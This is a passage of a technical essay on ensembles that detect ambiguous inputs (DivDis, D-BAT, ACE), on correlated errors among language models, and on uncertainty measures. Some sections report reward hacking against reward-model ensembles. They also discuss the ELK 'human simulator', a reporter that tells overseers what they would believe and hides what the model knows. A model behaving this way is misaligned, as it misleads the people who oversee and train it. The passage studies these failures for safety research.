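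With two classes this failure is easy to overlook, because whenever two heads disagree about a photograph, one of them is right. The brightness head, for example, labels a cow on dark sand correctly by luck. Over many such photographs, each head would be right about half the time. With 16 labels, one of the two heads would get 12 or more right in only about 8% of trials, so if the better head gets only nine or ten right, an engineer should suspect that neither head has learned the right rule. DivDis's selection step would still keep that head, because it picks the one with the most correct answers, however few.

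### Several architectures and separate encoders

Benoit and colleagues suggest using a different architecture or kind of pretraining for each hypothesis. In their constructed experiment, running D-BAT once with MLPs and once with ResNet18s would have produced one good head on either unlabeled set, but it would have required a second training run and left more heads to choose from. Pairing one ordinary model of each type would not have been enough, because on the first unlabeled set the two rules disagree on half of the images and are both wrong on the rest.

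Separate encoders, as in D-BAT, keep one head's training from removing features that another needs. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT did better than DivDis with all four ViTs that Benoit and colleagues tested, although other differences between the methods could explain this. D-BAT did worse than DivDis with the ResNet50 pretrained with labels. In Daniels and colleagues' comparison, ACE and DivDis, which used a shared encoder, often did better than D-BAT, but each D-BAT model was trained with half the usual batch size and half the epochs. Separate encoders that start from the same pretrained weights also start out missing the same features.

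A network's heads can still disagree when most of the network is frozen. Rubinstein and colleagues trained only the last two layers of a large pretrained ViT, in ensembles of five. With the DivDis or D-BAT loss, the members gave an average of 1.04 distinct answers per slightly corrupted image, compared with 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble. The version of the researchers' own method that best detected corrupted images raised this average to 5.00, the maximum. It also averaged 5.00 on clean images, so the number of distinct answers could not separate the two, and only a finer score based on the predicted probabilities could.

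### Stronger pretrained features

Recent pretrained networks usually contain the intended concept on the standard benchmarks. *$A^2$* (2026) reports results on the original Waterbirds for DINOv2, a family of networks pretrained without labels. Refitting only the last layer, using background labels, gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% with a small network and 94.0% with a medium-sized one. Without background labels, the small network reached 78.7% when given the centre of each image but 32.4% when given random crops. The birds tend to be in the centre, so part of the higher score comes from cropping out the background.

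No single best network has emerged. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compared four pretrained networks after training on one image per class. With randomly chosen images, DINOv2 led by more than 20 points on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. But it had the lowest average on Waterbirds, where results varied widely between runs.

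Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which rescales the features so that they vary equally in every direction. This removes the advantage of a background that varies widely. Whitening needs no background labels and improved robustness on standard benchmarks, but the source data must include some examples that break the correlation between the intended and spurious features. When one training example in ten does so, the whitened classifier gives the intended feature about 46 times as much weight as the spurious one, on a common scale. This figure assumes the setting of their theorem and the noise level from their simulations. As the exceptions disappear, the two weights in the formula approach equality. The classifier would then follow a blend of the two features, like the diagonal on the grid, which is a poor first model for D-BAT.

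*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports more than 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data. Zaazou and Thomas started from CLIP and SigLIP 2, networks trained to match images with text, which scored only about 51% when they classified the birds using text descriptions of the classes. In these networks, the features of a scene are close to the sum of the features of its object and its background. Zaazou and Thomas pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds, averaged the features so that the backgrounds largely cancelled out, and trained the network to produce that average for the bird on any background. A linear classifier could then learn the type of bird from completely correlated data.

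This repairs the classifier by making the extractor discard the background, so the engineer must already know that the background is the misleading feature. It would also be a poor basis for an ambiguity detector, because the heads could no longer represent the background, which is one of the two conflicting concepts. They would not disagree about a waterbird on land, even though the labels leave its class open.

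## Classifiers that agree although the question is open

A detector treats an input as clear when its heads agree on the answer. Their agreement proves the answer right only under conditions that a few trained heads don't meet.

### When agreement is proof

The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the class that fit every label. If the labels contain no errors and the intended concept is in the class, then it is also in the version space. So if all hypotheses in the version space classify an input the same way, that classification is correct.

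Suppose the class contains every threshold on a scale from 0 to 10, and the examples are labeled 0 up to 3 and 1 from 7 upward. Any threshold between 3 and 7 fits. These thresholds all give 0 at 2 and 1 at 8, so those answers are certain, but they differ at 4. Two trained classifiers might both put their thresholds near the middle of the gap, at 4.9 and 5.1. They would then agree on 95% of the interval between 3 and 7, although the labels don't determine the answer anywhere in it.

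Every premise can fail in practice. The intended concept may be one that no head can learn. A single wrong label can exclude it from the version space, which contains only concepts that fit every label. Even twenty heads are only a sample of the version space.

Adding more heads may not reveal the ambiguity, because training doesn't draw them at random from the version space. If it did, and 10% of the version space disagreed with the rest on an input, two heads would agree on that input 82% of the time and twenty only 12% of the time. A large network can represent practically any labeling, so for every input outside the source data, its version space contains classifiers that give each answer. When heads on such a network agree, they do so because training favors one answer, not because the labels require it. If the class is limited to functions that training can reach, the whole version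 space can agree on an input, but nobody can list those functions to check whether it does.

### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, began with Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In 1988 Rivest and Sloan asked for classifiers that never err and rarely decline. Two years later Kivinen showed that this can take an exponential number of examples, even when the concept is a rectangle and the data are uniform. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) instead allowed a small error rate and obtained a guarantee for arbitrary test inputs, including those chosen by an adversary. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs the unlabeled test inputs in advance.

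1. It trains a classifier $h$ on the labeled examples.
2. It searches the class for the hypothesis that matches $h$ on every training example and contradicts it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. It rejects the inputs on which the two differ, then repeats the search on the rest.
4. It stops when no hypothesis contradicts $h$ on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

The proof relies on the intended concept fitting every training label, so the search could always choose it. If $h$ were wrong on more than ε of the test inputs and Rejectron had not rejected them, the intended concept would disagree with $h$ on exactly those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. D-BAT's worst-case argument has the same form, but Rejectron's search is exact, so finding no further disagreement is evidence that $h$ makes few errors on the inputs Rejectron accepts.

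With $n$ labeled examples and $n$ test inputs, the following limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, both for the error rate on the test inputs and for the share of ordinary inputs, from the training distribution, that the algorithm rejects:

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, $d$ is 3, so with δ at 0.01 the limit is 9.3% for 10,000 examples and 1.1% for a million. With 10,000 examples, the limit passes 100% once $d$ reaches about 350. Large networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful limit for them.

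The guarantee also requires a procedure that always finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors, and gradient descent doesn't always find it. The guarantee sets no fixed limit on how many test inputs the algorithm rejects, so the algorithm could reject nearly all of them when the data is very unfamiliar. The guarantee also weakens quickly when no hypothesis fits perfectly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best hypothesis is wrong on 1% of both the training and the test distribution, no algorithm can guarantee error and rejection rates both below about 3.5%.

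### Different seeds, same features

The members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random seeds, and nothing in their training encourages them to disagree. On Waterbirds-CC, Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble of two had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better member raised this only to 36.0%. Their version of a 2021 method by Damien Teney and colleagues, which pushes two heads to respond to different features of a pretrained network, reached 33.4%.

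If two members are each right on about 35% of a group of conflicting images, they can disagree on at most 70% of the group. The detector would then miss at least 30% of it, and possibly all of it.

In the three-dimensional version of the grid, independently trained classifiers relied on all three coordinates about equally, which helps to explain why seeds make so little difference. A seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, but every classifier still minimizes the same loss on the same labels.

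Training a linear classifier changes the weights of three equally informative coordinates by the same amount on average. Suppose one ensemble member starts with weights (0.1, −0.1, 0), another starts with (−0.1, 0, 0.1), and training adds 5 to every weight. They end with nearly the same weights, (5.1, 4.9, 5.0) and (4.9, 5.0, 5.1). On the input (1, −1, −1), where the first coordinate conflicts with the other two, their scores are −4.8 and −5.2. They therefore agree, even though the labels don't determine the answer. When one feature is much easier to learn than the others, like the digit in MNIST-CIFAR, every member learns that feature, so the members also agree.

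Classifiers that agree in this way can also be very confident. In the linear example, doubling an input doubles both scores, so the classifiers become more certain as the input moves away from the training data. Pagliardini and colleagues found something similar when they tested ordinary ensembles, which were about 99% accurate on normal 0s and 1s, on blended and extrapolated digits. The ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the classes.

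### Reward models that share a mistake

Chatbot developers use reward models, networks that learn from human preferences to score responses. When developers train a language model to get high scores, it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should prevent this if its members make different errors.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this idea with T5, a family of language models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies from scratch, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

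This disagreement was useful for summarizing Reddit posts. The candidate that a single large reward model ranked highest beat the original model's summary 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with separate pretraining. The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors, but a separate language model also favored the ensembles.

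Even the ensembles with separate pretraining did not stop reward hacking. After reinforcement learning with one of them, about half of an assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members scored these changes as improvements. However, when each member was used alone as the reward, lists reached 50% of answers for only three of the five. Their explanation, which matches the digit experiment, is that ensembles are uncertain near a decision boundary, but training pushes responses far from it, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong way.

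*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging over a growing ensemble removes independent errors, so the result approaches the true reward if the members are unbiased, but the biased reward if they share a bias. Disagreement between members can't reveal this shared bias. If member $i$ gives a response the score $r+b+e_i$, where $r$ is the true reward, $b$ the shared error and $e_i$ the member's own error, then the difference between the scores of members $i$ and $j$ is $e_i-e_j$, which doesn't depend on $b$.

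### Errors shared across companies

Combining models from different developers seems a natural remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested how different such models are, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made a similar comparison on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

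| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71, in pairs | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349, in pairs | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| GPQA | GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |

The chance figures for the leaderboards assume that a model that errs picks a wrong option at random, but some wrong options are more tempting than others. The GPQA comparison accounts for each model's tendency to favor certain answer positions, but it uses only 15 questions. For Claude Opus 4.7, the excess was based on 12 questions and was not statistically significant.

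Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors. More accurate models also share more errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure:

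$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy instead agree 94% of the time, κ is 0.67. The experimenters divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the experimenters controlled for accuracy.

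Later results suggest that variety alone achieves little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge statements as true or false. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false statements that both accept is

$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

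If two classifiers each err 10% of the time, both err together 1% of the time when their errors are independent, 4.2% when the errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 3.3% when the correlation is 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation again fell.

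They also devised a check that finds some shared errors without labels. For example, a model is given two statements separately, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If it accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. The check misses a shared error when both models accept only the false statement, because their answers are then consistent. A detector trained on labeled examples of shared errors reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 on familiar data, but at best 0.66 on new data sets.

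Judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). Among the panels tested, those that mixed frontier and open-weight models carried the most independent information.

The effect of shared errors also depends on the rule for raising an alarm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. An alarm triggered by any disagreement would therefore have missed a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, though it would probably also have flagged many that most models got right.

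Agreement between models can still be a useful signal. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that it can identify correct solutions better than process reward models, which score each step of a solution. But no measure of agreement can detect cases where all the models give the same wrong answer. The paper calls this remaining risk the "shared-error floor".

These studies test whether separately built systems agree on questions with known answers. Nobody trained the models to disagree on unlabeled inputs, so the numbers don't measure how often DivDis or D-BAT would miss an ambiguous input.

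### Requiring several reporters to agree

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Its central example is an AI, the predictor, that predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. The predictor may know that a thief has taken the diamond and faked the picture. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what happened. A reporter that is a "direct translator" reports what the predictor knows, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers on cases that people can label correctly, so the labels have a complete spurious correlation with what a person would believe.

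Some entrants proposed training several reporters with different data or seeds and keeping those that agree with the rest. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objected that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that obtaining even one would solve most of the problem. If training favors human simulators, selecting for agreement tends to favor them further. With eight simulators and two translators, for example, it would discard the translators.

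Other entrants suggested hiding random parts of the predictor's state from each reporter, hoping that some reporters would receive enough of it to translate but too little to simulate a person. The Alignment Research Center answered that simulation might need far fewer parts than translation, in which case almost every reporter that could translate could also simulate.

These cases are imagined, so they show that agreement can fail but not how often. They are also a smaller problem for a detector than for a method that selects for agreement. If eight of the ten classifiers were simulators and two were translators, they would disagree about the faked picture, and a detector would flag it. The detector would miss the fake only if all ten were simulators.

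### When a search for disagreement finds nothing

Defenders of DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can reply that these methods search harder for alternative answers than an ordinary ensemble does, because they reward heads for finding another way to fit the labels instead of relying on different seeds to produce one. The results on Waterbirds-CC support this, with 82.4% for DivDis and 36.0% for an ordinary ensemble. If such a search finds no alternative, that is better evidence that none exists than agreement between classifiers trained from two seeds.

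How much better depends on how often the search flags inputs that are ambiguous. Suppose an input is equally likely to be ambiguous or clear, and the search never flags clear inputs. If the search detects 90% of ambiguous inputs, an unflagged input has a 9% chance of being ambiguous. If it detects only 20%, the chance is 44%. An engineer could estimate the detection rate by planting a conflict, such as a colored mark that always matches the label in the source images but not in the unlabeled ones. But a colored mark is easy to learn, so finding it would be weak evidence that the search can find harder concepts.

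It is also hard to tell when a search has failed. Balanced DivDis heads, for example, always disagree on some inputs, because their loss pushes them to disagree on half of the unlabeled set. A more informative test would be to take a group of similar inputs on which the heads agree, give them the opposite label, and train a new head on these inputs together with the source data. If the new head can't learn the opposite label without losing accuracy on held-out source images, the search has failed for that group.

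Such a failure would show only that one network, trained one way with limited compute, found no good alternative. The shared answer could still be wrong, because the network may be unable to represent the intended concept or gradient descent may have missed it. If the search covers a whole unlabeled set, that set may also contain no conflicts. A failure to find disagreement bounds the error only if the search is exact, like Rejectron's, and covers a class known to contain the intended concept.

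## More concepts than heads

Nearly all the experiments described so far train two heads to find two concepts, but real data can contain many features that match the label. Photos of cows and camels might differ in background, lighting, season and distance from the camera. Two heads may then detect only some of the conflicts between these features.

### The four-part collage

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues built a test with four concepts. Each image joins a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, a garment and an object from CIFAR-10, and each part comes from one of two classes. In the training set, every part predicts the label perfectly. In each of the four test sets, only one part still matches the label, while the others vary at random. A classifier that relies on the wrong part scores about 50%. Thirty-two ordinary networks trained with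 different seeds all relied on the digit alone.

Lee and colleagues tried DivDis on these collages, using an unlabeled set in which the four parts vary independently. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best head or model for each part. The top row shows the accuracy a small network can reach when only that part is informative.

| Method | Digit | House number | Garment | CIFAR object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
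| Upper limit | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Teney and colleagues, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Teney and colleagues, 16 models | 96.6 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 58.4 |
| Teney and colleagues, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

With four heads, DivDis learned the digit almost perfectly and the CIFAR object hardly at all. The object is difficult for such a small network, but DivDis covered only 18% of the distance from chance to the upper limit on the object, compared with 63% on the house number. Doubling the width and height of the images didn't help; the four heads then reached 52.7% on the object.

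Four heads, the correct number here, did better than two on every part, but one concept still went almost unlearned. Lee and colleagues call it "crucial to use the correct number of heads", though an engineer wouldn't know that number outside a benchmark.

The method of Teney and colleagues needs no unlabeled images. For each training image, it computes how each model's top score would respond to small changes in the input features, which gives one gradient per model. It then penalizes every pair of models whose gradients point the same way:

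$$\delta_{ij}(h) = \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ stands for the input features and $g_i$ for the top score of model $i$. Adding models improved this method slowly. Going from 8 to 96 models raised accuracy by six percentage points on the object and twelve on the garment. Even in large collections, more models relied on the digit or the garment than on the other two parts.

Averaged over the four parts, four DivDis heads (73.5%) did about as well as eight of Teney and colleagues' models (73.7%), with far fewer parameters. The eight models are separate networks with 27,152 parameters in total, and memory and computation grow in proportion to their number. DivDis heads share everything except the last layer, so four heads need 3,496 parameters and each further head adds only 34. When Lee and colleagues made 16 or 32 of these models share weights in the same way, the models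 learned only the digit. On the larger images, 8 or 16 separate models also learned only the digit. The comparison isn't quite even, however, because DivDis had unlabeled collages in which the four parts were already separated.

### How one head comes to follow several concepts

The two-head result suggests that one head followed a mixture of the house number and the garment. If a head matches the digit on 98.1% of images and the parts vary independently, it can match the house number and the garment on at most 51.9% each. The scores of 66.5% and 62.5% must therefore both belong to the other head, unless they are averages over several runs in which that head learned different parts.

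The DivDis loss does not penalize such a mixture. Suppose head 1 follows the digit and head 2 takes a majority vote of the other three parts. All four parts agree in the source data, so both heads fit every label. On the unlabeled set, the heads use different parts, so their answers are independent, and each head gives both labels equally often. All three terms of the loss can therefore reach zero, just as they would if head 2 followed the house number alone. But head 2 matches each of its three parts on only 75% of images, so it does not reliably follow any of them.

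The mixture also makes a worse detector. Suppose that, in deployment, a conflicting image usually has one part that differs from the other three, and each part is equally likely to be the odd one. Heads that follow the digit and the house number would flag half of these images. Heads that follow the digit and the majority would flag only a quarter, because the majority doesn't change when only the garment, object or house number differs.

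Using four heads doesn't force each one to take a different concept, because DivDis compares heads only in pairs. Write $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the labels (0 or 1) that the four parts indicate, and let each head combine three of them:

$$a\oplus b\oplus c,\quad a\oplus b\oplus d,\quad a\oplus c\oplus d,\quad b\oplus c\oplus d$$

The symbol $\oplus$ again means "flip the answer when the bit is 1". In the source data all four bits equal the label $y$, and $y\oplus y\oplus y=y$, so every head is right. On the unlabeled set, the first two heads differ exactly when $c$ and $d$ differ, half the time. The same goes for every other pair. All six pairs are therefore independent and the loss is zero, but each head matches each concept only 50% of the time.

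These four heads would make a perfect detector, since they all agree only when all four parts agree, but they would be useless for finding a classifier that follows the intended concept. Training is unlikely to produce them, because networks are slow to learn such rules. Majority votes and other weighted blends are much easier to learn, so they are the more realistic danger.

Teney and colleagues note that with too few models, one may combine the intended feature with spurious ones, while with too many, several may each learn a fragment of the right solution. They offer no rule for choosing the number.

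### Why extra heads may add nothing

Benoit and colleagues increased the number of hypotheses from two to five and saw no meaningful gain. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's best worst-group accuracy stayed at 57.1%, while DivDis scored 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% with two, three, four and five hypotheses. On Office-Home, DivDis fell from 54.6% with three heads to 53.1% with five. With 64 heads, DivDis performed clearly worse. They did not test D-BAT with that many hypotheses because it would have required too much computation.

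These results are weaker evidence about missing concepts than they might seem. Waterbirds-CC is built around two concepts, so a third head may have had nothing useful to find. The collage has more concepts, and going from two heads to four helped there.

With two classes, though, D-BAT has a built-in problem with a third model. If the first two models confidently disagree about an input, the third can't contradict both. Let $p$ be the probability that it gives to label 1. Its disagreement loss on that input is

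$$-\log p-\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=0.5$. The third model therefore learns to be undecided on exactly the inputs where the first two concepts conflict. Where the first two agree, the loss pushes it to contradict them both, including on inputs whose label is clear. This might explain the flat result on Waterbirds-CC. It can't explain Office-Home, which has 65 classes, and where D-BAT stood at 62.6% with three, four and five models.

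DivDis has a different weakness, which is that its loss barely penalizes duplicate heads when there are many heads. The loss averages mutual information over all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of heads. Four heads form six pairs and 64 heads form 2,016. If two of the 64 are identical and all other pairs are independent, the average rises by only $\log 2/2016$, or about 0.0003.

### The number of combinations

With $F$ yes-or-no concepts, an input can have $2^F$ combinations of answers. The concepts all agree in two of these, and at least two disagree in the other $2^F-2$. Daniels and colleagues call the combinations with disagreement "disagreement groups", and the general form of ACE has a separate loss term for each one.

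| Concepts | Pairs of concepts | Disagreement groups | Ways to label the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,022 | about $4\times10^{307}$ |

With more than two concepts, the mix rate is the share of inputs on which at least two of the concepts differ. By default, ACE divides its bound on this rate evenly among the groups and rounds each group's share down to a whole number of inputs. The experiments use batches of 64 unlabeled images. With that batch size and a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 16 images per group when there are two concepts and two per group when there are four. With ten concepts, each group's share is 0.03 of an image, so ACE selects nothing and nothing trains the heads to disagree. Selecting one image per group would require a batch of at least 2,044.

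Pooling the groups avoids the rounding, because ACE then selects the 32 most probable pairings of an image with a group. But those 32 could all come from a few easy groups, leaving the other concepts undiscovered. The ACE paper does not test how serious this problem is. All its experiments use two heads, and its proofs cover only two concepts.

The last column of the table counts rules that fit the source data and treat all members of a group alike. An objection to HappyFaces, a benchmark from Aligned AI, the company that two of ACE's developers belong to, relied on a similar count. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. The expression and the word always match in the labeled images, and the task is to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

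In an online discussion of the benchmark, a commenter suggested sorting the unlabeled images into four clusters, two of which would also occur in the labeled data. Each of the two classifiers would assign opposite labels to the remaining two clusters, and the second classifier would reverse the first one's assignment. The commenter argued that if this simple method did badly, that might indicate that covering every possible split takes more than two classifiers.

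The objection has some force even when the clusters are perfect. The two unfamiliar clusters can be labeled in four ways, and the benchmark's two classifiers cover only two of them. The other two are "happy if either the face or the word is happy" and "happy only if both are", and someone might well intend one of these. The two classifiers are enough for flagging, since they disagree on every image in both clusters. They are inadequate only if the intended rule is one of the missing two or depends on something else in the picture.

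Without clusters, there are far more labelings to cover, since $n$ unlabeled inputs have $2^n$ possible labelings, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 photographs. No feasible number of heads could cover them all, and Benoit and colleagues proved that diversity alone doesn't guarantee that any of the heads is useful.

### Labels needed to pick the best head

More heads also means more candidates to choose between. Lee and colleagues give a bound on the number of labels this takes. Let $N$ be the number of heads, $\Delta$ the gap in error rate between the best head and the second best, and $\delta$ the accepted chance of picking the wrong one. Then it is enough to label

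$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

inputs drawn at random from the unlabeled set.

If every head's measured error is within $\Delta/2$ of its true error, the best head has the lowest measured error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, bounds the probability that a single head misses this margin by $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. Multiplying by $N$ bounds the probability that any head misses it, and setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

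For two heads, a 10-point gap and $\delta=0.05$,

$$m=\frac{2(\log 4-\log 0.05)}{0.1^2}=\frac{2(1.386+2.996)}{0.01}\approx 880$$

The number of heads alone has little effect on how many labels are needed, as 64 heads would need about 1,570. The gap matters far more, and if it shrinks to one point, two heads need almost 88,000 labels. Adding heads can shrink the gap, because two of them are then more likely to follow nearly the same rule. But confusing two such heads does little harm to accuracy.

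DivDis usually uses 16 labels, far fewer than the bound's 880. Part of the difference is that the bound is cautious, because it treats each head's error separately although all the heads are tested on the same examples. Suppose the two heads disagree on half of the unlabeled set, as DivDis encourages. On the other half they are right or wrong together, so those labels don't affect the choice between them. A direct estimate for the 10-point gap then gives about 130 random labels for a 95% chance of choosing correctly.

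Also, the 16 labels come from the inputs where the heads differ most, not from a random sample, so each one helps to choose between the heads. This roughly halves the number of labels needed, to about 65.

That is still four times 16, and the rest of the difference comes from the size of the gap. With a 10-point gap, the better head is right on 60% of the disagreements, and 16 random disagreements would identify it only about 79% of the time. With a 30-point gap, it is right on 80% of them, and the chance rises above 99%. If one head follows the animal perfectly and the other follows the background, a single disagreement is enough. MNIST-CIFAR is close to this case, and one chosen label or about 32 random ones were enough there. Sixteen labels are enough to choose between two heads that have learned clearly different concepts, but too few to separate a good head from a slightly worse mixture.

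### Ensembles of 50 and 100

Two projects from 2024 trained far larger collections, and each avoided part of the added computation. Rubinstein and Scimeca's method, Scalable Ensemble Diversification, applies a D-BAT-style disagreement term to one randomly chosen pair of models per batch, so the computation for that term doesn't grow with the number of models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs. At the largest batch size in the experiments, ten passes through ImageNet take about 50,000 batches, so each pair is chosen about 41 times on average.

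Averaging the models' predictions improved accuracy on unusual images, and more models helped. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings of familiar objects, a single model scored 44.7%, five diversified models 48.7% and fifty 53.8%. But an average can improve because errors cancel, without any one model having learned a new concept, so the accuracy of the best individual model matters more for finding an intended concept. On that measure, five diversified models only matched an ordinary ensemble with varied training settings.

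Pushing hard for disagreement also reduced accuracy. The ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images classified only 1.0% of normal ImageNet images correctly, so it was no longer comparing different ways of fitting the labels. The ensemble that was best at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object kept an accuracy of 82.9%, close to the single model's 85.4%.

In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attached 100 small heads to a reward model with two billion parameters, which increased its size by 0.03%. Each head's output includes that of a fixed random network, which keeps the heads from becoming identical without a loss that pushes them apart.

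The method then weights the heads instead of choosing one. Given a few labeled examples from a particular user or task, it multiplies a head's weight by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, for each mistake that head makes. This can help when every head mixes several concepts. Suppose three heads trained on the collage each predict the majority vote of the digit and two of the other parts, with a different pair for each head. Each head matches the digit on 75% of images, but a majority vote of the three heads matches it on 87.5%.

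One experiment used a five-dimensional version of the grid. All five coordinates were positive for one label and negative for the other, and the intended boundary was a random one through the whole space. Reweighting the heads worked better than fine-tuning the network when there were few labels, but fine-tuning worked better when there were more. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models match human preferences, the original model scored 88.4%. The 100 heads scored 87.1% with equal weights, 88.5% when reweighted using five labels per task, and 89.7% using ten. Weights chosen using the test answers reached 93.1%, so the heads could be combined much better than they were with ten labels per task.

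Most of the benefit from adding heads came between 5 and 25 heads, with little beyond about 50. On four other data sets, including satellite images and wildlife camera photographs, reweighting the heads did no better than weighting them equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that no combination of the 100 heads could express the behavior needed on those data sets.

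## Wrong labels and overlapping classes mistaken for ambiguity

The examples so far have mostly assumed that every source label is right and that every photograph shows its animal clearly. Real data sets contain wrong labels and unclear photographs, and both can make classifiers disagree. An engineer who mistakes that disagreement for ambiguity will look for a conflict between concepts that doesn't exist.

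Suppose someone mislabels a clear photograph of a cow on grass as "camel". In a second photograph, fog hides both the animal and the ground. A third clearly shows a cow on sand. Only the third is ambiguous in the sense used here, because the source labels don't show whether "cow" refers to the animal or to the grass.

| Photograph | Asking more people to label it | Giving a clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|
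| Cow on grass, labeled "camel" | Exposes the mistake, since most people say "cow" | Changes little |
| Animal hidden by fog | Leaves the answers split | Changes nothing |
| Cow on sand | Settles the matter only if people know which concept is intended | Settles it |

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the remedy for the foggy photograph is a new picture. A detector that can't tell these cases apart will lead people to choose the wrong remedy.

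### Separating noise from ignorance

Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from noise in the data, like the fog, and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge that more information could supply. The standard way to separate them uses entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. For an ensemble of $M$ members with average prediction $\bar p$,

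$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities, however spread out those probabilities are.

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two parts separately, contrasts an ensemble whose members all make uncertain predictions with one whose members each predict a different answer with certainty. The table shows both cases, and one in between, for two heads, with values in nats.

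| Probability of "cow" from each head | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the heads | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in every row, so it can't distinguish fog from a cow on sand, but the mutual information can.

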